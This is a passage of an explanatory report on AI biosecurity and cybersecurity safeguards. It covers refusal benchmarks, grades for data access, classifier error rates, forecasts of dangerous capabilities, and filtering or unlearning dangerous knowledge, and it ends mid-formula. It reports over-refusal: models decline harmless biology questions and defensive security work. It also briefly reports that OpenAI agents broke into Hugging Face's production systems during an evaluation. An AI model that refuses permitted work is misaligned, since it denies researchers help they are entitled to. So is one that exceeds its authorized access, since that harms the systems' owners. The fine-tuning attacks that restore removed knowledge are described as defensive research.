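| Tier | Prompts | Typical content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | the narrowest and most dangerous topics, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders | only vetted people who test safeguards |
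| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | legitimate research that is open to misuse, such as detailed virus engineering methods | verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | harmless biology, including general questions about alarming subjects | everyone |

Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of review. Ten of the 24 themes in the harmless tier are close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous knowledge. Some dangerous prompts don't name a pathogen and some harmless ones mention bioweapons, so a model can't do well just by reacting to frightening words.

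The benchmark gives two scores. The refuse score is the share of the 398 prompts in the top two tiers that a model declines, and the permit score is the share of the 144 harmless prompts that it answers. A model that refused everything would have a refuse score of 100% and a permit score of 0%. Marshall and colleagues gave each of 52 models every prompt ten times, and three smaller models voted on whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. A partial answer with warnings still counted as an answer.

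Refuse scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 47.1%. Most permit scores were above 98%, but Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, at 76.3%, because it refused about 34 of the 144 harmless prompts. Its mistakes were mostly near the boundary. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

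The overall scores would have hidden a gap in one theme, which the researchers keep secret. That theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it.

Separate scores for each tier can also show whether a model refuses more often when the prompts are more dangerous. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, reports that Beam refused 62.9% of the prompts in the most dangerous tier and 67.3% of those in the middle one. The difference is small, but a model that is supposed to be strictest about the worst topics should show the opposite pattern.

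Scores can change within weeks of a model's release. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, and SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports further changes in the autumn.

| Model | Period in 2026 | Refuse score | Permit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% to 73.5% | changed by about 2 points at most |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% to 52.3% | changed by about 2 points at most |
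| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% to 68.0% | changed by about 2 points at most |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% to 95.0% | changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.7 | early October to early November | 88.5% to about 80% | rose slightly, to about 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 29 to November 5 | steady at about 99% | 37.3% to 56.7% |

The autumn changes came from filters around the models, and Gemini's improvement probably did too. Such filters produced none of Gemini's refusals in May but almost all of them in July. A score published at launch may therefore be a poor guide to the safeguards users encounter a few months later.

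The refuse score measures a developer's policy better than it measures danger. It doesn't reflect whether an answer is accurate or useful, and the test leaves out jailbreaks, long conversations and languages other than English.

### Grades for biological data

BioTIER grades questions, but developers can also grade a model's training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), mainly for specialist models trained on genetic sequences and laboratory measurements rather than ordinary text.

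| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | everything not listed below, which is most of biology | none |
| BDL-1 | general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | how viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist or avoid detection | verified identity |
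| BDL-3 | what makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment | approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | what makes altered viruses worse than natural ones in these respects | screening beforehand |

At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would cover newly created data but not data that is already public. There would be guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast page about the proposal, reports an estimate that 1% of biological data would be restricted.

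The scheme assumes that a model needs both a virus's genetic sequence and measurements of what the virus does to learn the most worrying skills. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses thrive. If that approach works widely, data at the lower levels would be more dangerous than the scheme assumes.

Restrictions could also slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the early days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help once officials had recognized the outbreak, but the restrictions might still slow the response in the first days.

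### Grades for cybersecurity and chemistry

Linder and colleagues grade a cybersecurity request on five scales: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the work takes, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it. They don't combine these into one score, because organizations differ in how much risk they will accept.

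*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) uses a single scale from 1 to 4 to rate proofs of concept, which are small demonstrations that a software flaw is real. A level 1 demonstration only triggers the flaw. Level 2 gives an attacker a limited effect, level 3 a reusable means of attack, and level 4 a working attack or something very close to one. The researchers treat levels 1 and 2 as safe.

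To check the scale, two models were asked to build full attacks with and without a finished proof of concept. At level 4, the proof of concept raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27. At level 3, it raised them only from 14 to 17 out of 24, though the other model's rose from 11 to 18. The scale therefore seems to track how much an attacker would gain, at least at the upper levels.

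Commercial safeguards mostly failed to make these distinctions. Five of the seven closed models refused every proof of concept, including 157 at the two safe levels. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safer ones (93.0%) than of the riskier ones (75.8%). A crude rule that allows all explanations of flaws and refuses everything else would permit 73.3% of the safe requests and block every risky one. No model beat this rule on the benchmark's combined measure, although GPT-6 Astra came close. Nearly all the closed models' refusals came from the providers' filters, so the results reflect the filters' settings more than the behavior of the models themselves.

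Chemistry appears to have no public scheme as detailed as BioTIER, although SecureBio plans to extend its benchmark to chemical risks. *Blind Refusal* (2026) gives a yes-or-no test for chemical agents, explosives and drugs. Under this test, knowledge is dual-use if someone could take it from a helpful answer and use it to do harm in a completely different setting. The test separates a real hazard from a harmless request set in an alarming story, but it doesn't grade how severe the hazard is.

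### How well do the labelers agree?

Every scheme needs someone or something to assign the labels. In Saebo and colleagues' study, three security experts scored each proof of concept. Any two of them gave exactly the same score 52.5% of the time. They agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time, which means they disagreed about roughly one case in six. Random labels in the same overall proportions would agree on safe or risky about 54% of the time, so the experts clearly shared a standard.

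Many benchmarks leave out items that experts disagree about. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three experts discussed 300 candidate cybersecurity requests and kept 150 that they all agreed on. BioTIER also required consensus. This makes the labels reliable, but a filter will probably do worse on real requests than on these benchmarks, because real requests include the disputed ones.

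Keyword lists are easy to run, and anyone can inspect them. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) describes a system that screens training data with three tiers of keywords. A list will flag an encyclopedia article just for naming a pathogen, but it can miss a dangerous method that doesn't name one. For this reason, BioTIER includes both harmless prompts that name a pathogen and dangerous prompts that don't.

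Classifiers, which are models trained on labeled examples, can take the surrounding text into account. The labels determine what they learn to treat as dangerous. Linder and colleagues say that developers usually write a policy first, then train the classifier on a mix of human- and machine-made examples based on it. If the policy is vague, the classifier may apply it inconsistently.

Language models can label far more text than experts can. BioTIER's three automatic graders agreed on about 96% of the replies they judged, but they only had to decide whether a reply answered the question, which is easier than the security experts' task of deciding whether the question was dangerous. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct, because models can all be wrong in the same way.

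### When dangerous documents are rare

Even an accurate classifier removes mostly harmless documents if dangerous ones are rare enough. Consider a hypothetical collection of a million documents, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate) would remove 950 dangerous documents and 9,990 harmless ones.

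dangerous documents removed = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

harmless documents removed = 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

dangerous share of everything removed = 950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

The classifier also leaves 50 dangerous documents in the collection. If 1% of the documents were dangerous instead of 0.1%, the same classifier would remove 9,500 dangerous documents and 9,900 harmless ones, so about 49% of the documents it removed would be dangerous. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% in the original collection would also raise that share to about 49%.

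The 9,990 lost documents are only 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, but the losses are unlikely to be spread evenly across subjects. BioTIER's results suggest that mistakes are concentrated near the boundary between dangerous and harmless material. If the collection had 20,000 harmless documents about virology and all the false alarms were among them, the model would lose about half of them. People could check the 10,940 flagged documents, but at five minutes each, this would take more than 900 hours.

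The same arithmetic applies to filters on users' requests, since most people who ask about biology mean no harm. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that sent risky requests to a weaker model. One of its executives said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Two months after the launch, Anthropic adjusted the biology filter to reduce false alarms. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related handovers by about 85%, and that the company expected the largest improvements for everyday health and educational questions.

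### How wide should the margin be?

Refusing harmless questions that are close to dangerous ones mostly affects researchers who work in those areas. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist asked several models about a way of selectively breaking open human cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other models answered, and the biologist graded the best two reports, both from open-weight models, at 85%. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describes working with frontier AI in bioengineering as a daily experience "of frustration".

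Blocking too much can also make people less safe. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Saebo and colleagues report that leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models.

The case for a wide margin is that wrongly answering an attacker might contribute to a pandemic, which is far worse than the time a scientist loses to a wrong refusal. Attackers also disguise what they want, and a filter with a narrow margin would be easier to get past. Anthropic's September report said that state-linked actors routinely evade its access controls. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts, cited by Bettelheim and Owens, 70% said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two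 to three years.

In the invented example, the classifier removes about 10.5 harmless documents for every dangerous one, so using it is worthwhile if keeping a dangerous document does more than 10.5 times as much damage as losing a harmless one. The disagreement can be expressed as different estimates of this ratio of damages. A biosecurity specialist would put it far higher than 10.5 for instructions that could help start a pandemic, but it could be close to zero for a textbook passage that is also in every university library, because removing the passage would prevent very little harm.

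How much harm a refusal prevents also depends on whether other models will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts, so an attacker whom Claude refuses can often get an answer from another model. This weakens the case for strict rules at a single company, although a weaker model's answer may be wrong or less useful. Marshall and colleagues conclude that developers should agree on a common minimum standard. Every developer would restrict the same small set of topics and leave the rest of biology open, which would give researchers more freedom than the broadest current filters do.

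Developers may be able to avoid some over-blocking without changing where they draw the line between dangerous and harmless knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 began answering many more harmless prompts in November while still refusing about 99% of the dangerous ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter while still answering harmless questions. But BioTIER's dangerous prompts don't include jailbreaks, so its results can't show whether Opus 5.5's earlier, broader refusals had also been stopping attackers who disguised their questions.

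## Can harmful capabilities be predicted before a model is trained?

A developer that rates how dangerous different knowledge is before training a model can still change the training text. There is no model to test yet, so the developer has to predict its capabilities from that text, the computing budget and the results of earlier models. These are fairly good evidence of which facts the model will recall, but much weaker evidence of whether it will manage long tasks such as breaking into a computer network.

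### Counting mentions in the training text

Models are more likely to recall a fact that appears often in their training text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how recall depends on both the subject and the size of the model. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50, and checked whether the references were real. For 16 models of known size, the scores roughly followed a formula:

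recall quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × log P + b × log S + c))).

P is the number of parameters, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the results. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic comes up in training. Each tenfold increase in P adds a fixed amount to a total, and each tenfold increase in S adds a smaller fixed amount. The formula then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

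Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores across four model families. A tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while a tenfold increase in the literature on a topic raised it by about 0.08 across all four families. By these rough averages, making a model ten times larger improves its recall of a topic as much as a 600-fold increase in the literature would. A developer should therefore expect a much larger model to recall obscure material that its predecessor got wrong, even if both were trained on the same text. The formula can't predict whether the model will recall any particular fact, and a model that remembers a citation doesn't necessarily know a laboratory method.

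Developers have the training text, so they can count mentions directly. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) counted how often the names of countries and cities appeared in the Pile, a public collection of 210 million documents, and how often a country and a city appeared in the same document. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) trained small models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and measured recall against the number of times each fact had appeared in training. It did not just record the first correct answer, because a model can get a fact right and later get it wrong.

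Other tools work backwards from a model's answers. OLMoTrace, for example, searches the public training text of the Olmo models for passages that match an answer word for word. Tracing requires a trained model, but a developer could trace the dangerous answers of its last model and check whether the same documents are in the next model's training text. Outsiders can't do this for most leading models, because their training text is private.

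### Facts that no document states

Even a perfect search of the training data would find only what someone has written down, and a model may be able to infer things that no one has. Early models were poor at this. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, on invented facts, leaving out some that followed from the others. BERT learned to apply some rules of inference but struggled with others. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of early research, models could recognize that robins can fly if the prompt stated that a robin is a bird, but training them on the same premise did not make them more likely to predict this.

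Current models can write down the premises they recall and reason from them before answering, so they depend less on having seen a document that states the conclusion. GPT-6 Astra, for example, partly predicted the results of unpublished experiments on viral shells and found two previously unknown flaws in browser software. No search of its training text could have listed those flaws in advance. Such a search can help a developer estimate what a model will recall, but it can't rule out that the model will infer something harmful from what it recalls.

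### Forecasting from computing power and earlier models

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. The report warns that these laws describe past results, so they may fail at larger scales than anyone has tried. The best-known laws forecast how well a model will predict new text, not how well it will score on a virology exam.

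*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score developers can expect a model to reach after all later training, given the computing power used to pretrain it. The estimates follow another S-curve, based on computing power instead of size and topic. The curve changed comparatively little over time for four of six tasks, but it changed more for the other two, so forecasts for those two would have been less dependable.

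Researchers can also predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a version of this method that condensed seven benchmark scores for each of 77 models into three numbers. These numbers gave more accurate predictions than computing power or parameter count did. But a planned model has no scores yet, so a developer would first have to extrapolate the three numbers from smaller models in the same family. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability, cites earlier research that found individual benchmark scores only moderately predictable from computing power.

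Reinforcement learning makes forecasting harder because the same amount of computing power can produce different gains. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), one training mix raised scores on a mathematics competition by 9.52 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of computing power, compared with 5.66 for another. A straight line and an S-curve both fitted the early results well but gave different forecasts for longer training. The better forecast depended on the training run and the benchmark. The average of five benchmarks rose more smoothly than some of the individual scores, so a forecast of general ability may look more dependable than one of a single dangerous skill.

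There has been less research on forecasting dangerous capabilities this way. Scores on WMDP's biology questions rose with model size in the Llama-3 family, which suggests that exam knowledge increases with scale. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) improves forecasts by accounting for how many hints a model receives, but leaves safety tests to future research. It also notes a shortage of public "scaling ladders", which are series of models of increasing size trained in the same way. Only one of the five model families it used had been built as a ladder. A large developer can train its own, but outsiders have few ladders on which to test a forecasting method.

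### Testing snapshots during training

Once training begins, a developer can start to replace forecasts with measurements. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots of a model during training. It judges the risk from both the capabilities of the version it plans to release and the trend across the earlier snapshots. If scores are still rising quickly near the end, the last stage of training may add more capability.

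Outsiders can't always see the trend. For its biology tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic published only the highest score that any snapshot achieved on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate the most the model can do, but it doesn't show whether the scores had leveled off.

Early snapshots are probably most informative about recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined six snapshots of an Olmo model and found that the model already recalled frequent facts more easily early in pretraining. The link between frequency and recall then grew stronger.

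Skill at long tasks can appear more abruptly. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. No model had completed one of them, "Cooling Tower", until AISI tested a newer snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that, on other hacking tests, an early snapshot of Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026 was much better.

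If no snapshot completes the whole task, a count of successes shows no trend. AISI therefore also records how many steps of an attack a model completes, which can reveal progress earlier.

A developer can see a trend and still not know when it will cross a threshold. In one of Anthropic's exercises, graders estimated how long people without the model would have needed to match the work of teams that used it. The estimate was 8.4 working days for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15 for Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz considers the latest increase modest, but doubts that Anthropic's method would detect a sudden change in advance.

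### How recent forecasts turned out

Experts' forecasts in biology have been wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

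Forecasters then overestimated what novices could do with language models in a real laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial. The median forecasts were that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with both the internet and language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters were somewhat too optimistic about novices in general, but their larger mistake was overestimating how much the models would help. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

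Forecasts of cybersecurity capabilities have erred mainly by expecting progress too late. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted that models would solve 90% of Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. According to Epoch AI, the April 2026 version of Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum, so the result came about eight months before the central estimate and at the very start of the interval.

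AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The change roughly doubles a one-year forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time, and a year later that length would be about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

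Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six of AISI's tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Six tasks are too few for an accurate estimate, and AISI had never presented its curve as a prediction. But the tests were evidently becoming too easy. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra soon beat a harder test, the most difficult range AISI had built.

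### Why long tasks are harder to forecast

A model can recall a fact in one step, but an attack on a network may take dozens, and one mistake can ruin it. One of AISI's cyber ranges has 32 steps. If a model had the same chance of success at every step, could not retry and made its mistakes independently, a small improvement in its reliability at each step would greatly increase its chance of completing the whole attack.

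| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A developer who counted only completed attacks would see almost none until the model was already quite reliable, and then a rapid rise. Real agents can often notice a mistake and try again, so their results won't follow this table exactly.

Forecasts also have to allow for what people will build around the model. The February 2025 study forecast that models would score 54% on a programming benchmark in January 2026 with simple agent software and 87% with better software. That gap comes entirely from elicitation, and planned training compute is little help in predicting it. The study also didn't allow for a large increase in the computing power models use while answering. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures the trend, but gives them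 up to 100 million on its ranges and thinks even more would probably help.

Good scores on short tests don't guarantee success at a long task. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 and an early snapshot of Opus 5 each to run a 24-hour protein-design project with a $10,000 budget and deliver 30 designs. Opus 5 had matched or slightly beaten Mythos 5 on several automated biology tests. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, but Opus 5 produced only 17 in one attempt and none in the other, because it got stuck checking its own work. These were only three runs, and the snapshot was not the finished model. Still, a forecast based on the short tests would probably have put the two models much closer together.

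### Choices that are expensive to change later

Before training, a developer can leave documents out, whereas removing the same knowledge from a finished model requires further training and may not work completely. Results from Smith and colleagues suggest that leaving out only some of the documents may achieve little. If mentions in the training text have the same effect as publications in their formula, removing nine-tenths of the mentions would lower the recall score by about 0.08, and a model 2.3 times larger would make up the loss. This may understate the benefit of filtering, because a larger literature adds new facts as well as repeating old ones. Still, it suggests that a developer should filter more thoroughly when planning a larger model.

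The developer can also choose a smaller model, or pause a long training run at set points for testing. Once it has trained the large model, it has spent the money and has to protect the model even if it decides not to sell it. When Anthropic saw how much more capable Claude Mythos Preview was than earlier models, it decided against general release and gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. That reduced the chance of misuse by customers, but someone could still have tried to steal the model's parameters.

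Security has to be ready before training produces capable snapshots, since a developer can't recall a stolen copy. Forecasts can help set the deadline, but only with a generous margin. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A developer that had planned to finish its security work when the trend reached a dangerous level could have been more than a year late.

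## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out or removed?

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering documents out of its training text, or try to remove the knowledge after training. To check whether either worked, the developer compares scores from before and after the change. When knowledge is removed from a finished model, the "before" score comes from the baseline assessment. A filtered model never had the knowledge, so researchers train a second model on the unfiltered text and use its score instead.

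A fair comparison on a four-choice test looks at how much of the score above chance (25%) has gone:

share removed = (before − after) / (before − 25%).

A fall from 85% to 40%, for example, is 45 of the 60 points above chance, or 75%.

Even a large fall in the score doesn't prove that the knowledge has gone. The model may be refusing, or, like the password-locked models, it may need only a little training to use the knowledge again. The change may also have ruined the model's other abilities. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient ascent, a crude method that trains a model to make dangerous text less likely, on the open-weight model Qwen3.5. The model's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing. But its score on the broad exam MMLU also fell, from 82.4% to 28.1%, and it could no longer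 solve any of the school mathematics problems in another test.

Scores on WMDP, the dangerous-knowledge test, can also be misleading. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, so a model that knows no biology could still look fairly capable. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

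### Filtering out whole documents

Anthropic tested filtering on models it trained from scratch. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that scored every training document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team removed documents that scored above a threshold, then trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one on the filtered text and one on the unfiltered text.

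Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic reports this 2.9-point drop as a 33% relative reduction, because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be from about 25% to 41%. Scores on prose, code, general knowledge, and harmless chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. The results for mathematics were noisier.

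The experiment is encouraging about useful skills but less informative about dangerous ones, because the unfiltered model had so little dangerous knowledge to begin with. Current models, by comparison, score around 85% on WMDP. The team also didn't test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

Chen and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how well it filters training text. On test documents written by language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was slightly better at spotting harmful text than a much smaller model trained on labeled examples. Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the training text, so the team tried using it as a second check after the small model. This slightly raised the score on dangerous questions of the model trained on the filtered text, when it was meant to lower it, possibly because real web documents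 differ from the artificial ones. The team used the small model alone.

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on larger models and attacked them much harder. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages:

1. A list of keywords, drawn from 24,453 papers related to biological threats, picks out documents that contain at least two of the terms. About 92% of documents pass without further checks.
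2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and decides which ones to remove.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. For the main part of pretraining, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had flagged, 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier only in one version of the final stage of pretraining, where it cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

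The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. On dangerous questions presented without the alternative answers, the filtered models scored at about chance, with no visible loss of general ability. They still scored well below the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of threat-related papers. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal state when it processes dangerous text. It quickly stopped working even when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

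The attack was long compared with those in earlier research, but it took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. That is far less computing than an attacker could buy with the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed in its test of gpt-oss. The result therefore shows that filtering withstands a casual attacker, but not necessarily a well-funded one.

Filtering also failed when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer using the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the paper. They point out that someone who can find the paper could also read it without a model's help. This is less reassuring when the model is an agent that can search for and combine many papers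 on its own.

The team also added false information about biological threats to the training text, hoping it would interfere with learning the truth. This brought no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The false documents may have taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

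### Filtering inside documents

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole article, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous skills, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

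The medical features in a sparse autoencoder were used to label a sample of text, and a small classifier trained on that sample labeled the rest. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced each medical token.

Removing tokens did less damage to biology than removing documents for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest model trained with blank markers in place of the removed tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one of its answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. On biology, it scored slightly worse than the unfiltered model.

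Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, though Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models learn from the few passages a filter misses. Small increases in labeling errors made the filter much less effective.

Filtering a subject out of the training data doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning to refuse questions about it. The token-filtered model learned to refuse about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that to do this, the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar from unfamiliar material. It was worse at telling one medical specialty from another, so a developer probably couldn't teach it to refuse only some topics within the filtered subject.

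### Filtering genetic data

Developers of biological models can leave out genetic sequences in the same way. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model of this kind, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes a way to test that exclusion by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version on sequences from the excluded kind of virus. The test compares how well the model predicts the effects of mutations and the severity of disease before and after fine-tuning. It also applies probes to the model's internal state, as an attacker with the parameters could.

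The choice of test sequences can strongly affect how much knowledge seems to return. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), 926 of the 1,461 test sequences from viruses that infect humans come from one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. A model that relearned only that family could appear to have recovered most of the missing knowledge, so the researchers repeated the fine-tuning and the tests without retroviruses.

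### Training against a subject during pretraining

Filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject but doesn't train it to do badly there. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added such training to filtering. They also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and removed the most medical documents until 20% of the training tokens were gone. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

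ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × (slope of the loss on ordinary text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η × (slope of the loss on medical text).

Here θ is the model's parameters, η is the size of a normal step and c is the strength of the suppression. The first kind of step makes the model better at predicting text. The second makes it worse through gradient ascent, the same method that ruined Qwen3.5, but here the ordinary steps in between kept repairing the damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

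Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the models on medical papers and counted how many tokens each needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 13.53 |
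| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20.36 |

The twentyfold increase is large in relative terms, but 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 16 long novels, or 0.010% of the tokens used in pretraining. Every method Glarou and Jaggi tested eventually failed. Suppression also harmed the model's biology performance somewhat more than filtering alone did.

Filtering looks far weaker in this experiment than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filtered models withstood training on 305 million tokens. The choice of test probably explains much of the difference. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes much less training than learning enough facts to answer questions. When Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack on their two largest models and tested them on medical questions, the suppressed models still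 scored lower at the end than those with document filtering alone. By then, models with token filtering had become as hard to restore as the suppressed ones.

One of their side experiments shows how misleading an "after" score can be. The optimizer, the software that adjusts the parameters, normally keeps a running record of recent steps. When ordinary and suppression steps shared one record, a 224-million-parameter model became much worse at predicting medical text than when each type of step had its own. Yet fine-tuning restored the shared-record model's medical ability sooner, and sharing a record also did far more damage to biology.

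### Unlearning a finished model

Once a model has been trained, its developer can't filter the training data without starting again, but it can try unlearning. This normally requires two collections of text. The forget set covers the knowledge to remove, such as papers on dangerous virology, and the retain set covers what the model should keep, such as ordinary encyclopedia articles.

The best-known method is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), published with WMDP in 2024. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, set out its objective, which training tries to make as small as possible:

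total = F + α × R

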